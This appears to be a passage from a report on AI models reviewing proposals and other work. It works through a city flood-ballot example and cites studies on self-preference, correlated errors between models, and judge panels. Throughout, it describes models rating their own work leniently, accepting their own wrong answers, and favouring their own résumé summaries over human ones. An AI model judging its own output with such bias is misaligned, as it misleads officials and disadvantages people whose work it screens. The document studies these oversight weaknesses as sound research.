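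The paper is inconsistent about which model was the judge. In the text it is Claude Sonnet 4, but in a figure caption GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates the same code. If the caption is right, part of the gap may come from the difference between the judges rather than from authorship. The general pattern doesn't depend on this comparison, though, because across many pairings of judge and author, ratings rose most when both were the same model.

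Inflated scores also make a pass mark less reliable. Suppose the model gives other models' faulty flood proposals 4 out of 10 on average, so the official sets the pass mark at 6 and few of them get through. If the model scores its own faulty proposals two points higher because it is still in the chat where it wrote them, their average reaches the pass mark and about half could pass.

A fair test would therefore use the model's own proposals, with the mistakes it naturally made, in the exact format the city plans to use. An engineer would have to identify those mistakes first. Planting a costing error is easier, but because the model didn't make that error, the test could miss any special leniency it has toward its own mistakes.

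### What a fresh context changes

The simplest remedy for implied authorship is to ask for the review in a fresh context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much this helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five deliberate errors, and reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives the F1 scores.

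| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh context | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| The original request and the work, in a fresh context | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.7% |

Review in a fresh context clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, but its lead over a single review there was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed a significant lead, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified and that the lead was not significant without that run. The fresh reviewer found 27% of the errors, and the reviewer in the original conversation found 28%.

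This benefit is much weaker than the code ratings would suggest. One possible reason is that the errors were inserted deliberately, while self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's genuine attempts. Also, the same-conversation reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. The program that matched reported errors with the real ones used Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors that the fresh reviews found.

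Repeating the review does not reliably improve the results further. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes an experiment by the same researcher in which a second round produced 62% more false alarms and lowered overall performance.

A fresh context also removes information a reviewer may need. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested this with 47 software designs, each missing three decisions from an earlier conversation. A reviewer that received the conversation found about one more of the three missing decisions per design than one that didn't. The two did about equally well at finding faults visible in the document itself.

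The same could happen with the flood proposals. Suppose the official said early in the chat that the levee must not block the school's emergency exit, and the finished proposal does not mention the exit. A reviewer in a new conversation could not notice the omission. The official can copy the requirements into the new conversation and leave out the model's arguments for its own proposals. One reason to test this first is that reviews in Song's study scored lower with the original request than without it, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

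For the flood ballot, a fresh context is still worth using because it takes little effort and removes the sign of authorship that had the largest effect on ratings. But the text will still be in the model's own style, and the model will still hold any false belief that led to a mistake.

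## Shared errors between the model that writes and the model that checks

An impartial reviewer can still miss most of a proposal's errors if it shares the author's mistaken beliefs. Giving the reviewer a fresh context or hiding who wrote the proposal does not make its errors independent of the author's.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals for various cities, and 20% of them have a serious flaw. A screener accepts 95% of the sound proposals and 10% of the flawed ones. It passes 760 sound proposals and 20 flawed ones, so 2.6% of the accepted proposals are flawed. In general, if a share f of the options is flawed, and the screener accepts a share w of the flawed options and a share s of the sound ones, the flawed share of what it accepts is

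f × w / (f × w + (1 − f) × s)

Suppose the screener wrote the proposals itself, and that this multiplies its odds of accepting a flawed one by five. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance of acceptance means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Five times that is 0.56, which is a probability of 0.56/1.56, or about 36%. The screener now accepts 71 flawed proposals instead of 20, and the flawed share of accepted proposals rises from 2.6% to 8.6%. It still treats sound proposals as before, so a test of only sound proposals would show no change.

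### Accepting one's own wrong answers

A fivefold rise is within the range that researchers have measured, at least for small models. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that take both images and text and have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered five collections of questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. The researchers kept the 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one in a fresh context, without telling them which model had written it. Every acceptance among the resulting 122,364 verdicts was therefore a mistake.

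Some models accept nearly anything, and some write mistakes that fool every checker. To separate these tendencies from a special weakness for one's own mistakes, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

log odds of acceptance = v + g + d + m

Here v is the general leniency of the verifier (the model that checks), g is how easily the generator's mistakes get past any verifier, and d adjusts for the collection of questions. The term m applies only when the verifier wrote the answer. Raising e to the power m gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise for the verifier's own mistakes. Like the swap with another model's wrong answer described earlier, this keeps ordinary difficulty from being mistaken for bias.

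All six odds ratios in the second column of the table were well above 1. The other columns come from a smaller test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. They show how much more often, in percentage points, a model accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for own mistakes | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own correct answers |
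|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

In the flood calculation, the smallest of these ratios would raise the flawed share of accepted proposals from 2.6% to 5.1%, and the largest to 11.4%.

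The smaller test was meant to show whether models favour their own answers, right or wrong. On average, models' extra acceptance of their own answers was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). No single model showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for testing six, and for MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio, the extra acceptance was almost equal for wrong and correct answers. That pattern looks like ordinary self-preference, but it could also occur if a model accepts any answer it would have given itself, so the test cannot fully separate favouritism from a stable belief.

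Another experiment, in which researchers hid the first answer and had the same model solve the problem again in a fresh context, gives more direct evidence of stable beliefs. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer was the same or compatible with the same mistake. When the researchers rescored 1,503 of the wrong answers, the second attempt was correct in only 8.3% of cases. A city that asks a model to estimate the price of pumps again in a new chat may get the same wrong price, and could easily take it for confirmation.

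Jin and colleagues mention shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes, but do not claim to know the mechanism. Their models were also poor checkers in general, accepting 71% of their own wrong answers on average. Medical images seem particularly hard, since false acceptance in a separate comparison was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on everyday images. A large model that reads written proposals may have an odds ratio much lower than 8.53, so that figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

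### Self, same family and another family

If a model accepts too many of its own mistakes, a related model may accept them too. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a larger Llama 3 checking a smaller one), and answers from models in other families. They used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics, science and common sense.

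They measured the benefit of a checker as "verifier gain". Suppose a model keeps writing answers to a question until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct. So

Gain = precision − accuracy of the generator

In the flood calculation, 80% of the proposals are sound before screening. An outside screener with a precision of 97.4% gives a gain of 17.4 points, while the model that wrote the proposals, with a precision of 91.4%, gives a gain of 11.4. Lu and colleagues checked the formula by allowing generators up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the real improvement well.

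Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The developers' further training in reasoning had a similar effect in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, making them better at checking other families' answers and worse at checking their own.

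Models also accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar. The researchers measured similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Family is therefore only a rough guide, and two unrelated models that write very similar solutions may be a poor match for checking each other's work.

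Part of the pattern may come from how the comparison is made. If a generator is right 90% of the time, no verifier can raise its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. A strong model that checks itself always faces this limit, while its average over other model families includes weak generators with more room to improve. Strong models' mistakes also tend to be on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easily each generator's mistakes pass verification, but Lu and colleagues compared plain averages.

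They suggest that the gains may also be small because some models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of answers by DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If they are right, self-review may add almost nothing even for a model with no unusual blind spots, because the model has already corrected the mistakes it can find.

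Lu and colleagues also found larger gains for logic and mathematics than for factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku means reading its rows, columns and boxes, which is much easier than solving it, but checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. The finding supports the earlier distinction between slips, such as a wrong total in a budget, and mistaken assumptions, which a second reading is less likely to catch.

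### Mistakes that different developers' models share

Models from different companies share more mistakes than one might expect, so using another developer's model as the checker may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

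Models agreed more on their mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, so a buyer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

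Agreement can easily exceed the random-choice baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key itself is wrong, good models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked as a mistake. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions, and whether one fails is independent of whether the other does, both fail on 4%. At the 60% rate, they give the same wrong answer on 2.4%. A city would also need to know whether the 4% is right, which Kim and colleagues' figure does not show.

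Such agreement affects screening. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case good judges would also agree about them. But an applicant whom one model undervalues cannot count on another model to correct the mistake.

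Shared mistakes also distort scores. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model under review, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether judges favour similar models in general. They needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both usually right. Theirs has the form

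κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually give the same answer on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

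Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

More accurate models score higher, so Goel and colleagues measured the correlation between score and similarity after controlling for accuracy. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. The adjustment is imperfect because the accuracies came from multiple-choice questions and the scores from free text. Still, the pattern appeared for every judge and extended to similar models outside the judge's own family. Barring the judge from competing is therefore not enough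 to make a contest fair. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found.

### Judges of a different design

If models built the same way share mistakes, a judge built differently might not share them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads a text and a rubric and gives a probability for each permitted verdict, without a written explanation. The researchers compared both with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 5,003 verdicts for which human ratings existed. The texts included student essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

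The comparison used the 12 mistakes about which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of texts. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if mistakes were independent. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Jev's confidence therefore did not protect against shared errors here, because the other judges were likely to repeat its most confident mistakes.

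These samples show the worst overlap. Across all of Jev's mistakes, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points, depending on the set. A "mistake" here is a departure from human ratings, and on the sets with several raters, the raters themselves disagreed about the texts in 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. The judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the raters knew, so agreement among judges could reflect the same missing instruction rather than the same flaw in training.

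Training may still link models that look unrelated. An OpenAI model labelled some of the examples in the Decider's training data, and that model is a sibling of one of the three judges. A city that compares only company names would miss such a connection.

The Decider differed usefully from the three LLM judges on one set, essays by language learners. It gave the same level as the human raters 47% of the time, while the LLM judges did so between 14% and 30% of the time. Rounding accounts for some of this gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. An unusual design can therefore help, but it didn't on most of the other sets.

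### When a model catches its own mistakes

A second look by the same model may still provide useful information. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice questions. Each model first chose the option whose text had the highest probability per token, and the probability of that option relative to the others served as one measure of confidence. The same model then read its choice and judged it true or false, which gave a second measure.

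On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the self-check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555, hardly better than guessing, to 0.886.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC for the same model rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. It fell from 0.614 to 0.494 for a DeepSeek model and from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama, so TinyLlama was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. One would expect these results if a misconception persists from the first reading to the second, although Phalod cautions that two sets of questions cannot cleanly separate kinds of error.

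The first measure, the average probability per token, was also easy to beat. A simpler measure, the total probability of the option's text, often worked better than the self-check on TruthfulQA and needed no second reading. The second reading is worth doing only if the self-check outperforms the signals already available.

Stronger models have shown an ability to check their own work on much harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent mathematical competition problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and 29 models then tried to reproduce their marks.

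When each of the three models checked its own solutions, it usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had solved correctly. A checker that accepted every step would exactly match the share solved, so exceeding it only shows that the models usually rejected more bad steps than good ones.

Gemini caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This looks like the effect that Jin and colleagues found, but Gemini's mistakes may simply have been hard for any model to find, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions. GPT-5 had less trouble with its own mistakes, so here the model that wrote a solution was not the worst choice to check it. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps, whichever model had written them.

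The weaker outsiders did far worse. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught at least three-quarters of all incorrect steps, while Llama 3.3 70B caught only about one in ten. The Llama model had written none of the solutions and had no reason to favour them, but it accepted nearly every step. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but a similar gap could exist between any strong generator and a cheap outside checker.

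### Choosing a second model or a panel

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the flaws missed by the first it catches. In the example of the 1,000 proposals, suppose that two screeners each accept 95% of sound proposals and 10% of flawed ones, and that their mistakes on sound proposals are independent. The city keeps only proposals that both accept. After the first screen, 20 flawed proposals remain.

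- If the second screener's mistakes on flawed proposals are independent too, it passes two of the 20, and the flawed share falls from 2.6% to 0.3%.
- If it passes half of them, the share falls only to 1.4%.
- If it passes all 20, the share stays at about 2.7%, and the city has lost another 38 sound proposals for nothing.

Each screener's individual accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the city could not tell from a table of these accuracies which case it was in.

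The same reasoning limits how much a panel can add. If n judges score an option, and their errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of their scores is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation, five judges count as five. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants suited jobs, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that value, five judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and 20 are worth 1.5. However many judges join, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.54. The true correlation may be lower, because the researchers measured errors against one human rating, and any mistake in that rating counts as an error shared by all the models.

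Panels of judges have also helped little in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch combined their judges into juries that took the median verdict, and no jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. They also simulated having a decision model judge everything and pass only the uncertain cases to an LLM judge. This often saved money, but with the fast, low-priced LLM judges it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. On the learners' essays, the Decider came closest to the human ratings, but a jury could have outvoted it.

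Asking one model repeatedly helps even less, because each vote comes from the same training. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B do up to 16 quick checks, took the majority vote, and saw almost no improvement. Letting it reason for longer in a single check raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100. If a city has a limited budget for a strong model, one long review may be better than a majority vote over many quick ones.

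Suppose the city's generator is also its first screener, and that it has passed 36 of every 100 flawed proposals, as in the fivefold case above. Three possible second screeners would leave very different numbers:

| Second screener | Share of the 36 it accepts | Flawed proposals left |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, with independent mistakes | 40% | 14 |
| Strong, with similar mistakes | 80% | 29 |
| Weak, with independent mistakes | 90% | 32 |

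The weak outside model is the worst choice here, although it is independent, because it accepts nine in ten flawed proposals, much as Llama 3.3 70B accepted wrong steps. A strong model that makes similar mistakes to the writing model removes more flawed proposals, and a strong model that makes different mistakes removes by far the most. The second kind may be hard to find if the mistakes of capable models are becoming more alike.

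A disagreement between two models can be more useful than a vote. Jin and colleagues apply this idea to two answers from one model. The model answers a question about an image, then answers it again without seeing its first answer. If the answers differ, it writes a neutral question that would settle the difference and answers that question from the image in a fresh context, with both earlier answers hidden. It then decides which earlier answer the new one supports. Because the same model does every step, the improvement comes from asking a narrower question.

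The procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers from 71% to about 40%. The published averages imply that it also roughly doubled the rejection of correct answers, from about 19% to 38%. It needed about nine requests per answer, but the extra requests alone did not explain the result. On a smaller set of cases, nine ordinary checks with a majority vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for the procedure.

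When two models disagree about a flood proposal, the city can often settle the specific point in dispute without a model. If one model expects the pumps to cost twice as much as the other does, an official can ask a supplier for a quote, which does not depend on either model's training. But if both models make the same mistake about the price, there will be no disagreement to prompt the official to check.

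Before choosing a second model, an engineer could collect proposals that the generator wrote, mark the serious flaws, and have the generator screen the proposals. The engineer would then give each candidate reviewer the flawed proposals that the generator passed, mixed with sound ones so that a reviewer cannot do well by rejecting everything. The best candidate catches the most of these flaws while rejecting acceptably few sound proposals. It may not be the model with the highest overall accuracy, or the one from the company least connected to the generator's developer.

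## What a biased screen does to a shortlist of proposals

A reviewer's bias changes the flood ballot only if it changes which proposals get through. That depends on how the city selects them and on whether the model wrote the whole list.

If the model wrote all 40 proposals and gives each the same bonus, the top five stay the same, but more proposals can reach a pass mark. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the official sets the mark so that 10% of proposals would pass without the bonus. A bonus of 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, raises that share to about 16%, so six or seven of the 40 proposals would pass instead of four.

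### Human and AI proposals on one list

The bonus also matters when the model's proposals compete with proposals by people. Take a pool of 50 human and 50 AI proposals, with the same average quality and the same spread. The city wants the ten with the highest scores, and the model gives every AI proposal a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations. Let t be the score needed to reach the shortlist, in standard deviations above the human average, and let Φ(t) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below t. Then

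50 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 50 × [1 − Φ(t − 0.3)] = 10

which gives a t of about 1.45. Each human proposal has a 7.4% chance of reaching the shortlist, and each AI proposal has a 12.6% chance. On average, AI proposals take 6.3 of the ten places.

| Bonus for AI proposals, in standard deviations | AI proposals among the ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 1.0 | 8.7 |

The effect is stronger when the shortlist is shorter. With a bonus of 0.3, AI proposals take 56% of the places on a shortlist of 50, 63% on one of ten and 67% on one of two. Few proposals score far above the average, so a small shift in one group's scores changes the proportions there more than near the middle.

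The damage would be hard to notice. Only about 1.3 of the ten places go from human to AI proposals, and if the scores are otherwise accurate, the human proposals that drop out were barely better than the AI proposals that replace them. The average quality of the shortlist falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. The harm falls mainly on the people whose proposals drop out. The city also loses whatever those proposals had in common, such as local knowledge.

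If residents added 20 equally good proposals to the model's 40, they could expect 1.7 of the five places on the ballot. A bonus of 0.3 for the model's own proposals would reduce that to 1.1.

### Evidence from hiring

Some applicants write their résumés with a language model and others don't, so employers already screen mixed pools. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested what happens when a model also does the screening. They used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, all written by people before language models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text and within a set length range. Each model was then shown its own summary and the human one in random order and chose which was stronger.

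The researchers defined bias as the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the other. If a model chooses its own with probability p, then

Bias = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a bias of 82 points means that it chooses its own summary 91% of the time. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the researchers found biases of 67 to 82 points in the five larger models. The bias was 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, and the smallest model did not favour its own summaries.

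Such an adjustment cannot capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people, recruited online, to compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these raters thought the human version was better. If the raters were right, this was harmful self-preference. However, each rater compared only 30 pairs, and they may have had little experience of hiring.

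The bias was much weaker between models. DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 12 points against GPT-4o's summaries and 15.5 against Llama's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human judgments as the standard of quality, none of the three models showed a significant bias against another model's summaries.

Part of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference may therefore be a general preference for machine-written text. Their experiment can't separate the two, because no model compared a human summary with another model's summary. If the preference is general, switching to another company's model would not help the city's residents much.

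The summaries in each pair described the same candidate, so a slight preference for one style could decide every comparison. In a real pool, candidates also differ in experience. The researchers therefore simulated shortlists, in which a model chose four of ten résumés. The ten were two versions of each of five candidates' résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with the model's own. An unbiased screener would choose, on average, two résumés with human summaries and two with the model's.

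Xu and colleagues report that the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business fields such as sales and accounting. If these percentages are ratios, AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, and on that reading AI versions took about 2.6 to 3.5 places. The set-up may also exaggerate the effect, because a screener that avoids listing the same person twice has to choose between the two versions, as it would in a direct comparison.

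The researchers tried two remedies. They told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and they had it vote in a panel with two small models that showed little self-preference. The table gives the bias against human summaries in points:

| Judge | Original bias | Told to ignore the source | Panel with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
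| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The panel may be worse than it looks. If the two small models flipped coins, the panel would choose the large model's own summary with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the large model's probability of choosing it when judging alone. This halves the bias whatever p is. GPT-4o's bias would fall from 82 to 41 points without any improvement in judgment, and the coin flips would also halve its preference for summaries that really were better. The panel was less biased, but a city would also need to know whether it chose better summaries.

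The instruction is very easy to add. It worked well for Llama but left most of the bias in the other two models. The written warning that Barzdukas and colleagues tried on news summaries had no effect on undeserved votes.

### When one model wrote the whole list

Even when a model screens only its own proposals, bias can change their ranking if it raises some ratings more than others. In the code experiments by Khullar and colleagues, for example, ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

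Suppose eight of the 40 flood proposals are sound and 32 are flawed. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of one point, and the sound proposals score two points higher on average. A shortlist of five would contain about 4.2 sound proposals and 0.8 flawed ones. If the model adds a point only to the flawed proposals, the shortlist would contain 2.6 sound and 2.4 flawed.

A shared blind spot, such as the mistaken belief that pumps are cheap, can have the same effect, because it raises the scores of only the proposals that rely on pumps.

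A long list may also offer less choice than its length suggests. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Although they showed it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, only about 200 ideas per topic remained after a program removed near-duplicates.

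If quality is normally distributed, the best of 4,000 independent ideas should lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 200 about 2.7. A better screener can't make up this difference because it can only choose from the ideas on the list.

### A model and a person choose from the same ideas

The same model then ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament that paired ideas with similar scores. This made the experiment an early test of self-review on proposals without an answer key. Separately, the paper's first author chose the ideas he considered best from the same pool. Each selection contained 49 ideas, and only 17 were in both. Two random selections from about 200 ideas per topic would still have shared far fewer, about two.

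The researchers also asked 49 experts to write one idea each. A model put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Chosen by the model | Chosen by the person | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.64 | 5.81 | 4.84 |
| Excitement | 5.19 | 5.46 | 4.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.34 | 6.44 | 6.61 |
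| Expected effectiveness | 5.47 | 5.55 | 5.13 |
| Overall | 4.85 | 5.34 | 4.68 |

The person's selection scored higher than the model's on every measure. The overall gap of 0.49 understates the difference in judgment, because the 17 shared ideas count in both averages. Judging from the numbers of reviews, the gap was about three-quarters of a point on the other 32 ideas in each selection. But one person made all the choices, and he had helped design the study, so another expert might not have done as well.

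Si and colleagues had first tested the ranker on submissions to a machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. When they later tested it on the ideas from the study, it separated the top quarter from the bottom quarter with only 53.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was hard for people too, since half of the human reviewers predicted the other half's verdicts only 56.1% of the time. A city could make the same mistake by testing a screener on finished projects and then using it on proposals that nobody has tried.

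All the models in that study are now old. *IdeaTaste* covers six models released between April 2025 and September 2026, though it tests what they propose rather than how they rank proposals. It compares how closely the models match the 2026 papers with a human level, which is how closely those papers match one another. The models reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than the papers' approaches and research plans.

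When agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could choose any topic in automated research, their proposals were still too similar, scoring 13 out of 100 for diversity of ideas, compared with 88 for the published papers. The score rose to 63 when the researchers assigned topics and let later agents see earlier proposals. A city could similarly ask for separate lists on levees, drainage, buyouts and warning systems instead of one list of 40 proposals. Asking for more proposals would probably help less, because some sets of proposals remained far below the human level of diversity even when the researchers made them up to 17 times larger.

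In the blind review, eleven people scored 192 proposals and papers from 0 to 100. The AI proposals scored 58 for presentation and the papers 63, but for expected success the proposals scored 50 and the papers 71. Proposals with no counterpart among the papers scored only 47 for expected success. A judge that relies on presentation could therefore miss most of the difference in quality.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. The papers describe completed work, which should raise their scores for expected success. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as machine-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so a dislike of AI text could have affected the scores. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, so matching the papers does not necessarily mean higher quality.

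### Models that seldom oppose a proposal

Research ideas and policy proposals both compete for attention, but a policy proposal may also be something a city should not do at all, so a reviewer has to be willing to reject it.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) compares models with people who comment on proposed US federal regulations. Agencies invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments, selected 558 rulemakings and asked models how each proposed rule should change. They used other models to split the comments into separate claims and compare the generated claims with those people had made.

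Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed the proposal, compared with 30.4% of human claims. The researchers also give a breakdown for GPT-5-mini:

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The question probably explains part of the difference, because asking a model how a rule should change invites it to suggest a modification. The 30.4% figure isn't the correct rate of opposition either, since people choose whether to comment and those who want to stop a rule have more reason to. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3, are also no longer current.

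For the flood ballot, the model's reluctance to oppose proposals matters most if it reviews them one at a time. It might recommend the levee with a better maintenance schedule and the buyout with a longer notice period, and so remove neither. Ranking the proposals avoids this because one has to come last. The official could also ask whether the city should carry out a proposal at all before asking how to improve it.

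The models also spread their criticism more widely than people did, commenting on 78% to 99% of the provisions in a proposed rule. People commented on 46% and concentrated on a few. A model that gives every clause similar attention may mention a fatal flaw without giving it enough weight.

The models also agreed with some groups more than others. Spangher and colleagues counted how often a model and a person took the same side when both had made a point about the same thing. GPT-5 agreed with 68% of industry's points and 61% of labour unions' points. Llama 3.3 70B agreed most often with government bodies, at 47%, and agreed with unions 26% of the time. Overall, the models agreed with people in 43% to 66% of these cases, while people agreed with one another in 75%.

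Telling a model to write as a union member changed its stance more than its arguments. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules did more to make its claims resemble people's, raising the share that matched a human claim from 18.1% to 24.7%. The researchers conclude that the models mainly lack information about what each group cares about. If so, a city would do better to give its screener records of what residents have said than to ask it to imagine being a resident.

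### What a rubric can and cannot fix

Someone has to choose a rubric's criteria and their weights. Suppose the levee scores 8 for protection and 3 for low running costs, while the buyout scores 6 and 9. If protection counts for 80% of the total, the levee wins by 7.0 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the buyout wins by 7.2 to 6.0. The model's scores are the same in both cases, so even an unbiased judge's scores would not determine which proposal should reach the ballot.

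In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) try to make such choices visible. Their tool scores AI governance proposals on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed the rubrics with help from subject experts and computer analysis of policy texts. Users can see the criteria and weights and decide whether they share those priorities. The researchers object to scoring proposals with commercial chatbots because the scores vary between prompts and models and the values behind them are rarely visible.

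The tool measures how strongly a proposal emphasises each attribute, not whether it would work. A bill can get a high score for safety because much of its text is about safety. Carvão and colleagues state this limit clearly, but a city that used similar scores to choose flood proposals would favour those that mention the right subjects. A model with access to the rubric could easily write such proposals.

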